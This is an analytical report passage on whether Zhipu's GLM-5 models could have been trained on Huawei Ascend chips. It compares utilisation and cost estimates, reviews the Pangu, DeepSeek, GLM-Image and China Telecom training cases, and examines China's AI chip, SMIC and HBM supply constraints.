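Some faults slow a run down or spoil it without stopping it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a 75-day run on 2,048 accelerators of an immature type. Its findings are evidence about new hardware in general, not Ascend in particular. Two slow machines held the whole cluster to 85% of its best speed, which rose to 98% once the engineers dealt with them. The team also noticed after 6,000 steps that the model's weights were drifting, which would have ruined the model by step 30,000. If Zhipu had missed a problem like that on any hardware, it could have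 lost weeks of work.

### Number formats and software

Training in FP8 uses less memory, moves less data and speeds up the arithmetic, but the 910 generation doesn't support it natively. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 teraFLOP per second for FP8 training on the H800, about 1.5 times the peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Developers still keep the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the component that chooses experts, in a more precise format.

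The lack of FP8 support probably mattered little for pre-training GLM-5, since Artificial Analysis gives the model's native format as BF16, a 16-bit format that Ascend supports. Zhipu did use FP8 in reinforcement learning, but 8-bit integers might have been a substitute. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that 8-bit integers make the 910C about as efficient as chips with native FP8, though this finding is about running models, not training them.

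Software is a larger obstacle. Xue and colleagues found that programmers have to manage more of the data movement inside the chip themselves on Ascend than with CUDA. They therefore often have to restructure CUDA code to make it efficient on Ascend, because a direct translation runs slowly.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports that large matrix multiplications, which are most of the arithmetic in a language model, kept Ascend's matrix units 85% to 95% busy. Sparse attention, which took about a quarter of the computing time, was much less efficient. In its slowest part, the arithmetic units were active less than 10% of the time because the chip was busy finding and moving scattered pieces of data. The run also launched more than 200,000 small programs in each training step, many of which only copied numbers or changed their format. Merging some of these made individual operations up to nine times as fast.

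Slow sparse-attention code on Ascend chips would hardly have delayed GLM-5's pre-training, because Zhipu used ordinary attention, which suits Ascend better, until near the end. It would have slowed reinforcement learning and GLM-5.2's extra long-context training much more. If Zhipu did split the work between two kinds of chip, this would have been a reason to keep the later stages on Nvidia hardware.

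Tuning the software also takes time. The *SIGMA* engineers spent 12 weeks raising utilisation from 10% to 21%. On 10,000 910Bs, the same improvement would have cut the pre-training of GLM-5 from about nine months to about four. Zhipu could instead have accepted the low utilisation and used twice as many chips, if it could get them.

### Mostaque's $25 million

Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, estimated that training GLM-5.2 cost about $25 million, 80% of it for post-training. The total is believable. Pre-training GLM-5 on H800s at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour would have cost $8 million to $16 million at 35% utilisation, or $19 million to $38 million at 15%. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for all the models Zhipu released in the year to September 2025 cost about $27 million in total.

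The split is harder to believe if the $25 million includes GLM-5's pre-training, because it leaves only $5 million for that work. At $1.50 per hour, $5 million buys 3.3 million H800-hours, and Zhipu would have needed 58% utilisation to finish pre-training within them. At $3.00 per hour, it could not have finished even at the chip's peak speed. Training in FP8 would lower the required utilisation at $1.50 to 38%, still above the range that Denain and Wu assume. On Ascend, pre-training would have taken 21 million card-hours, which $5 million would cover only if they cost 24 cents each.

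Mostaque's figures make more sense if they cover only what Zhipu added to GLM-5's base model. Then $5 million would pay for several trillion more tokens of pre-training, a generous amount for extending the context window. At $2.00 per hour, the other $20 million would buy 10 million H800-hours. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, because they spend much of their time generating text or waiting for slow tasks to finish. At 5% utilisation, those hours would provide a quarter of the computation used in pre-training. That would be a very large amount of reinforcement learning, but Zhipu has published nothing that rules it out.

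### Which chips fit the estimate?

Zhipu could have pre-trained GLM-5 in the second half of 2025 on 10,000 H800s or on 10,000 to 15,000 Ascend 910Bs. The model would have needed the same number of operations on either chip. The estimate therefore removes the objection that Ascend chips were too slow, but it is not evidence that Zhipu used them.

It could become evidence if Zhipu disclosed its cluster size and the dates of the run. For example, if 10,000 cards finished pre-training within a month, they were almost certainly not 910Bs, which would have needed nearly 90% utilisation. A run of three or four months on the same number of cards would fit the 910B much better than the H800.

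## Which large models have been trained on Ascend chips?

Huawei pre-trained two large language models on Ascend chips in 2025. One took more computation to train than GLM-5, and the other was almost the same size as GLM-5. In November 2026 the state-owned operator China Telecom said it had pre-trained a smaller model on Ascend. The only model Zhipu has said it trained on Ascend is an image model. A team in Shenzhen has used Ascend chips to further train finished DeepSeek models. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Ascend in 2025 and failed.

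### Pangu Ultra

Huawei's Pangu Team described the first model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). It has 135 billion parameters and is "dense", meaning it uses all of them for every token. The team pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, which is more than 1.5 times the estimate for GLM-5.

The cluster had 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, eight to a server, which matches the 910B. The team ran 128 copies of the model in parallel, each on 64 chips and processing different text. It divided each copy's layers into eight groups and assigned each group to one server, whose eight chips split the computation for every layer in the group. This kept the heaviest traffic on the fast links inside a server.

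The drawback of such a pipeline is that servers sit idle at the start and end of each training step. The last server can't begin until the first piece of text has passed through the other seven, and the first server runs out of work while the later ones finish. With p groups of layers and n pieces of text, the idle share of the time is:

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

At the batch size the team used for most of the run, each copy handled 16 pieces per step, so the idle share was 7/23, or about 30%. The team then gave each server six small blocks from different parts of the stack instead of one large block, so work reached the last server much sooner. The idle share fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or about 7%.

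With this arrangement the chips reached 43% utilisation. The team raised it to 52%, largely by merging operations. For example, chips normally finish a matrix multiplication before they exchange the results. The merged version divides the multiplication into small tiles and sends each tile's result while the chip calculates the next. At 52% utilisation and an assumed peak of 300 teraFLOP per second, pre-training would have taken a little over three months.

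The run was also stable. Deep models are prone to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can permanently damage the weights. The team added operations to keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range, started from smaller weights, and saw no spikes. The batch sizes in the paper imply about 1.7 million training steps. The team also ran the later training stages, including reinforcement learning, on Ascend.

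The finished model scored 80.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 74.2% against 71.5%. But it needed more computation to run, because it used 135 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-R1 used 37 billion. Before post-training, it also trailed DeepSeek-V3 on three of four programming tests. A few of its scores look too high, and some test questions may have been in its training data. For example, it scored 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the three rival models scored 85% to 89%.

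### Pangu Ultra MoE

The second model is the closest known match for what Zhipu supposedly did. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which the same team published a month later, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. GLM-5 has 744 billion, with 40 billion active. The team trained its model on about 6,000 chips and says it designed the model for the 910B.

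The team first simulated about 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited the hardware. The 910B is fast at arithmetic relative to its memory and connections, so it does best with wide layers, which need more arithmetic for each byte moved. The best design had 61 layers and trained nearly 15% faster in the simulation than one of the same width with 66 layers. None of the eight best designs had more than 70. GLM-5.2 has at least 75, which is weak evidence that Zhipu did not design the GLM-5 family for training on the 910B, though Zhipu may have accepted slower training in return for a better model.

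Utilisation began at 18.9%. The team raised it in four steps:

- It saved memory by recalculating only selected activations and moving others to the server's ordinary memory, which brought utilisation to about 22%.
- It overlapped communication with calculation, for about 24%.
- It cut the time that the chips spent waiting for instructions from the server's ordinary processors, for about 28%.
- It merged more of the small operations, for 30%.

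The network between servers was much slower than the links inside them, so the software handled traffic between experts in two steps. It first copied tokens to the other servers, then sorted them among the chips within each server. It also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load.

The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed it would have needed 226 days to process GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens. A cluster of 15,000 chips would have needed about 90 days if speed had grown in proportion to the number of chips. These times match the earlier estimate for 20% utilisation, not 30%, probably because Huawei's figure includes the attention calculations that the six-FLOP rule leaves out.

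The model matched DeepSeek-R1 on most tests. It scored 81.3% on AIME 2024 and 75.3% on GPQA Diamond. The two models tied at 70.0% on AIME 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 65.9% to the model's 64.3%. Huawei must have trained the model at length, because a short test of the hardware could not have produced one this good.

By May 2025, Huawei had shown that 910Bs could train a model of GLM-5's size. Zhipu still might not have been able to do the same a few months later. Huawei's engineers had the chips' designers as colleagues, and they could choose a model to fit the hardware. They also trained both models with Megatron and MindSpeed, not with MindSpore, which Zhipu is said to have used.

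In September 2026, three months after GLM-5.2 came out, Huawei released the code for all the main training stages of a newer model, openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Other companies can now start from that code.

### GLM-Image

Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026) reports that Zhipu named the server, Huawei's Atlas 800T A2, and the framework, MindSpore. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) adds that Zhipu used Huawei's system from data preparation to model training.

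GLM-Image is much easier to train. It consists of a generator with 9 billion parameters, which works out what the picture should contain, and a decoder with 7 billion, which turns the result into an image. At 18 bytes per parameter, training both parts together takes about 288 GB of memory, not counting activations. A server with eight 64 GB chips has 512 GB. Zhipu could therefore have put a complete copy on every server and avoided most of the difficulty of splitting a model across hundreds of chips.

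The model was competitive but not the best of its kind. *Refining Words in Pictures*, a review on DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 84.78% on DPG-Bench, which measures how well images match detailed descriptions. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 88.32% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 88.63%.

GLM-Image shows that Zhipu had people who could train models on Ascend chips and was willing to say so publicly, but it shows little about the company's largest models. The South China Morning Post reported that it was still undetermined whether Ascend chips were suitable for training Zhipu's flagship models.

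### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 in Shenzhen

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (reported in James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). In July the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published a technical report, *SLAI T-Rex*, which is probably about the same project because it covers the same model and type of chip.

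The institute wanted to make DeepSeek's models better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It first continued pre-training on text about the subject, then fine-tuned the models on worked examples. For the pre-training text, software generated and solved optimisation problems. A language model then separately wrote a program to solve each problem from a description in words, and the team kept the text only if both answers agreed. The training was "full-parameter", meaning it could change every weight in the model, whereas many developers save memory by training only a small add-on.

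DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, improved its average score on four operations research tests from 70.2% to 77.3%. The smaller V4-Flash improved from 60.5% to 71.8%. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini (67.8%) and GLM-5.2 (56.6%), though neither had special training for the tests.

Much of the rise in utilisation from 12% to 34% came from reorganising the work. The team split the attention layers across two chips instead of four, which reduced the traffic between them. While the chips waited for routing information, the team had them run the "shared" expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. For the slowest operations, the team built an AI agent that rewrote the code and tested each version on the hardware. The agent made the most time-consuming part of sparse attention about 1.2 times as fast.

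#### Why post-training is a weaker test

A training step is much the same in pre-training and in this kind of post-training, so *SLAI T-Rex* is good evidence of how fast the 910C can train a very large model. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.

The difference is how long the hardware has to keep running. In its published stability test, the institute fine-tuned V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. The run finished without numerical errors, but it covered at most 840 million tokens, or 0.003% of what Zhipu used to pre-train GLM-5. Pangu Ultra took about 2,000 times as many steps. A small numerical fault might do no visible harm in 800 steps but ruin a model over a million. A cluster of thousands of chips also has far more parts that can fail.

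Post-training also starts from a model that already works. DeepSeek had done the expensive pre-training before the institute began, so even a disappointing run would have left a capable model. If pre-training fails, the developer may have no usable model after months of computing.

The institute's work doesn't cover all of post-training either. The institute lists reinforcement learning for AI agents as a future project, while Zhipu used reinforcement learning heavily for the GLM-5 family. The run is therefore better evidence that Zhipu could have extended GLM-5.2's context window on Ascend chips than that it could have done all of the model's post-training on them.

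### DeepSeek's own attempt

The best-known failed attempt to train a large model on Ascend is DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips and that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on them. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help with persistent technical problems, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

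DeepSeek's failure came only months after Huawei's success with Pangu Ultra MoE. Since DeepSeek's engineers were among the most skilled in China at optimizing for Nvidia hardware, the most likely explanation is that Huawei's methods did not yet transfer well to other companies' models. Zhipu probably pre-trained GLM-5 in the second half of 2025. To have done so on Ascend chips, it would have had to succeed at almost the same time as DeepSeek failed, with a model of similar size. That is possible, but it would have been a major achievement, which makes Zhipu's silence about it harder to explain.

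DeepSeek's next large models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash from April 2026, offer no sign that the problem had gone away. The starting weights of both carry the trace of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek probably pre-trained them on Nvidia hardware. The Shenzhen project came afterwards. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

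DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a STAR Market Daily report based on several industry sources. On 1 December, DeepSeek also released the software it uses to serve models on Ascend and vouched for the chips' performance in serving them, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). DeepSeek has not yet shown that it can pre-train a large model on the chips.

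### Other companies

The strongest recent case is Xing4.1-Preview, a mixture-of-experts model that China Telecom released in late November 2026. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore. Like Huawei, China Telecom adapted the model's design to the chip, according to *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026). The claim that the model was trained only on Huawei chips comes from China Telecom itself (Techkoll, *China Telecom säger att dess nya öppna AI-modell tränats enbart på Huawei-chip*, 2026).

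If the claim is right, a company other than Huawei can now pre-train a large language model on Ascend. Xing4.1-Preview would need only about two-fifths as much computation as GLM-5 for the same number of tokens, and it appeared nine months later, by which time Ascend's software had probably improved. But at 30% utilisation, the cluster of 8,192 910Cs could have pre-trained GLM-5 in about six weeks, or twelve if China Telecom counted each die as a chip.

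Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open-weight model yet trained entirely on Chinese technology. That would be wrong if Zhipu had trained GLM-5.2 on Ascend, since GLM-5.2 is open-weight and more than twice as large. An earlier South China Morning Post article also suggests that Zhipu did not train its GLM-5 models on Ascend. On 17 June, the day Zhipu announced the open release of GLM-5.2, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) named five models trained on Chinese chips, and the one from Zhipu was GLM-Image. Shen may have overlooked GLM-5, but it had been out for four months and would have been an obvious choice if it had been trained on Chinese chips.

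Shen's list also shows how loosely people use the word "trained". It includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, despite the Blackwell trace, and a preview of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Meituan describes the hardware without naming its maker, so LongCat-2.0 can't be counted as trained on Ascend chips, though it is a sign that Chinese companies have more than one alternative to Nvidia.

Some coverage still presents work on inference as training. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, ran under a headline about more models being trained on homegrown chips, but it quotes a Huawei engineer on a plug-in for running models. In the same article, the founder of the AI company MiniMax says limited computing power is the biggest constraint on its new M4 model.

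#### The unnamed chips of BaGuaLu-2

One very large training run on unidentified hardware may be linked to Zhipu. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University, tested training software on 12,288 chips. The largest model had 1.04 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and its run reached 35% utilisation. The paper evaluates speed and memory use, but not how good a finished model would be.

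The researchers call the chips "our vendor's GPU" and report 64 GB of memory and a peak of 480 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Those figures don't match the Ascend 910B or 910C, or Nvidia's H100 or H800, so the chips may come from another Chinese maker.

The researchers based their test models on Zhipu's GLM family, and two of them share a surname and first initial with the M. Zhai and J. Zhai listed on Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report. Zhipu may therefore have had access to this cluster or learned from the work on it. If Zhipu trained GLM-5 there, it would have needed neither Nvidia nor Huawei chips. No direct evidence supports this, and it would be hard to reconcile with the CUDA experiments in the GLM-5 report.

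### The cases compared

The table leaves out BaGuaLu-2 and LongCat-2.0 because nobody has identified their chips as Ascend. The last row gives the claim about GLM-5.2 for comparison.

| Model | Stage on Ascend | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | All stages | 135 billion parameters; 13.2 trillion tokens; 8,192 chips at 52% utilisation | Strong: detailed technical report by Huawei |
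| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | All stages | 718 billion parameters, 39 billion active; about 6,000 chips at 30% | Strong: detailed technical report by Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Training, abandoned | Unknown | Moderate: press report from unnamed sources |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | All training | 16 billion parameters in two parts | Good: announcement by Zhipu that names the server and software |
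| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning by the Shenzhen institute | 1.6 trillion parameters; probably about 1,000 chips at 34% | Strong on speed: detailed technical report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mid-2026 | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning by the Shenzhen institute | 128 chips; up to 840 million tokens in the longest documented fine-tuning run | Strong: detailed technical report |
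| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | Pre-training | 285 billion parameters, 17 billion active; 8,192 chips | Moderate: company claim in press reports |
| DeepSeek V5 | Planned training | Unknown | Weak: press report of a plan |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | All stages, according to press reports | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion active; supposedly 100,000 chips | Weak: no known first-hand source, and signs of Nvidia hardware |

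## How many advanced AI chips can China make?

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will probably produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. By peak arithmetic speed, they equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. In three or four months, about 15,000 older 910Bs could have done the pre-training that GLM-5.2 builds on, so Huawei's output is ample for a model like that but very little for all of China's AI companies, which want to train new models and serve millions of users. The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about a third of the 2026 chips depend on memory from abroad.

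### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The newest detailed estimates, from Epoch AI, are that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. These counts understate Nvidia's lead, because its newer products are many times faster than an H100. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's would be at most 6% of that, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

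If all 800,000 Ascends made in 2025 had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 610,000 H100s. Some were 910Bs, so the true figure was lower. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output. On that assumption, China will make the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2026, still under 5% of Nvidia's total.

Estimates for 2025 differ widely. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. The Decoder reported a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. For example, a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* implies about 300,000 chips for 2025, but counts only the 910C.

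Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory, since Huawei can't finish a chip without it. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by their speed relative to an H100. The column adds up to the equivalent of 870,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
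| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpile estimate starts with the roughly 13 million 16 GB stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese companies bought before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight, so the roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain 6.1 million stacks. If one chip in five fails during packaging, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make them. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because memory smuggled in during 2025 left more of the stockpile unused.

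The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But the total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

These numbers also make the press story about GLM-5.2 harder to believe. A cluster of 100,000 910Bs would have taken a third of the 910Bs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. Zhipu could also have used 910Bs made earlier, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends of all types in 2024. Even so, the cluster would have taken an extraordinary share of Huawei's output for a company that relied mainly on rented computing.

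### SMIC's process and yield

Huawei designs the Ascend. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints most of the processor dies on silicon wafers, and a packaging company then joins the dies to the memory.

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it uses an older type of lithography and exposes a single layer several times to get smaller features. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that this probably lowers efficiency and yield (the share of dies that work) in N+3, SMIC's newest process. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. According to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about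 three for a similar process.

Large dies suffer most from a low-quality process. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the formula gives a yield of 18% for a 910C die of about 665 square millimetres. It gives 35% for the Ascend 950's two dies, which are about 400 square millimetres each. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good dies per wafer. Real yields may be higher, because Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty cores switched off, but the calculation explains why it made the newer chip's dies smaller.

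Even with poor yields, SMIC's capacity probably isn't the tightest limit on production. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026, and that Ascend production needed at most 20,000. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. At a yield of 18%, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 3.5 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs.

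Huawei has to share those lines with others. Phone chips use the same family of processes, and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is also building its own factories.

### The shortage of memory

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack several thin memory dies and connect them vertically. One bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron dominate the business. Since December 2024, US rules have barred them from selling HBM to China.

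China's main hope for HBM is the memory maker CXMT. In October 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that only 20% to 30% of the company's HBM3E, a recent generation, was usable. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the figure for SK Hynix at about 70%. At those rates, CXMT has to process more than twice as much silicon as SK Hynix for each good stack. CXMT has sent samples to Cambricon and to Alibaba's chip division, so Huawei can't count on getting everything it makes. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

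SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM lines to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia's output is growing too, so Huawei's share would still be about 1%.

The shortage has raised prices. According to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier.

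Some buyers get HBM from smugglers. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes one method, based on an investigation by The Information. US rules ban sales of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have Samsung or SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak to be restricted and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

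Huawei has reportedly told customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The investigation that reported this relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Both memory makers say they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

### What makes a chip "domestic"?

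Huawei, a Chinese company, designs and sells Ascend chips, but their parts may come from elsewhere. Particle News reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C and found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

US rules forbade TSMC to make these dies for Huawei, so Huawei got them through an intermediary, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimates that it got more than 2.9 million, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that TSMC, rather than SMIC, might have made all or nearly all of the 910B and 910C dies.

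Zhipu probably pre-trained GLM-5 in the second half of 2025. The Ascends available then therefore came from a period when Huawei was relying heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Even if Zhipu had used only Ascends, GLM-5.2 would not have been the product of an all-Chinese supply chain.

The 950PR comes much closer to being made entirely in China. Its dies are probably from SMIC and its memory from CXMT. But SMIC's factories still depend on foreign machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

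### The Council on Foreign Relations study

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that the best American chips could soon be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. Its author, Chris McGuire, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He was arguing against the Trump administration's decision, announced a week earlier, to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Luke James cited the projection in his June article for Tom's Hardware.

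Nvidia and Huawei had both published plans for their next chips in 2025, and he compared the best chip each was selling or planned to sell. He used total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He then multiplied the chips' performance by the number each company might make, with a median and a high scenario for Huawei.

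| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median scenario, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026, which is halfway between the two scenarios, and a Huawei share of just under 4%, which is near the high scenario. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on the companies' own plans and on SemiAnalysis.

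The multiple of 17 is less certain than the production gap because it depends on when each product arrives. Epoch AI gives a similar multiple of 17.5 for 2027, but that appears to compare Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. Huawei's next chip, the 960, should be twice as fast as the 950, which would cut the multiple to about nine. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of the 960 by three quarters. McGuire had expected the 960 at the end of 2027. If Huawei keeps to the new date and can get enough memory, the multiple in late 2027 may be well below his projection.

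James's 60% figure for the 910C also comes from the study, but McGuire states it inconsistently. McGuire writes in one place that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, and in another that the H100 is 60% better, which would put the 910C at about 63% of the H100's performance. In an appendix, the comparison is with the H200. The figure originally came from DeepSeek's researchers and was about inference, so it only weakly supports McGuire's point that Nvidia's chips are better for training.

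### Huawei's large systems

Huawei admits that its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it joins many of them with fast connections to work as one machine. The CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable systems link 72 chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, is meant to link 8,192 Ascend 950s, and a successor planned for late 2027 would link 15,488.

When Huawei announced the Atlas 950, it claimed the system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system (Caixin Global, 2025). But the Atlas has 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's figures, each Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950.

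The extra chips need electricity and cooling. So do the connections between them, because links between distant racks have to be optical and need additional switches and light transmitters, which also fail more often than short copper cables. China can supply the power more easily than the chips. McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. If Huawei put every 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 into these machines, it could fill 39 of them.

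In Nvidia's system and the CloudMatrix384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips. It groups them into racks of 64, with 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the machine. Neighbouring chips have the fastest connections, but data for a distant chip has to share narrower links with other traffic, so the software must keep most communication local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works, and Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that the system makes up for the weaker chips.

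### The new chips of 2026

The Ascend 950PR went into mass production early in 2026. It performs 1,000 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8, about half as many as an H100, and its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's. In 16-bit arithmetic it is slower than the 910C, which McGuire took as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Its advantages are that it supports FP8 directly and that Huawei can make it without HBM. The 950DT, planned for the fourth quarter, uses the same dies but has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35.

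Assuming a price of $20,000, Epoch AI found that the 950DT offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. At the $37,000 that Reuters reported, it offers only about half as much. Per unit of computing power, it costs over six times as much as the B300, though Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 at the normal price.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips is strong. The company expected its revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in the autumn that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is credible, since Nvidia's chief executive had said his company's share there had dropped to zero. But Huawei conceded at its September conference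 that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

### Serving models on Chinese chips

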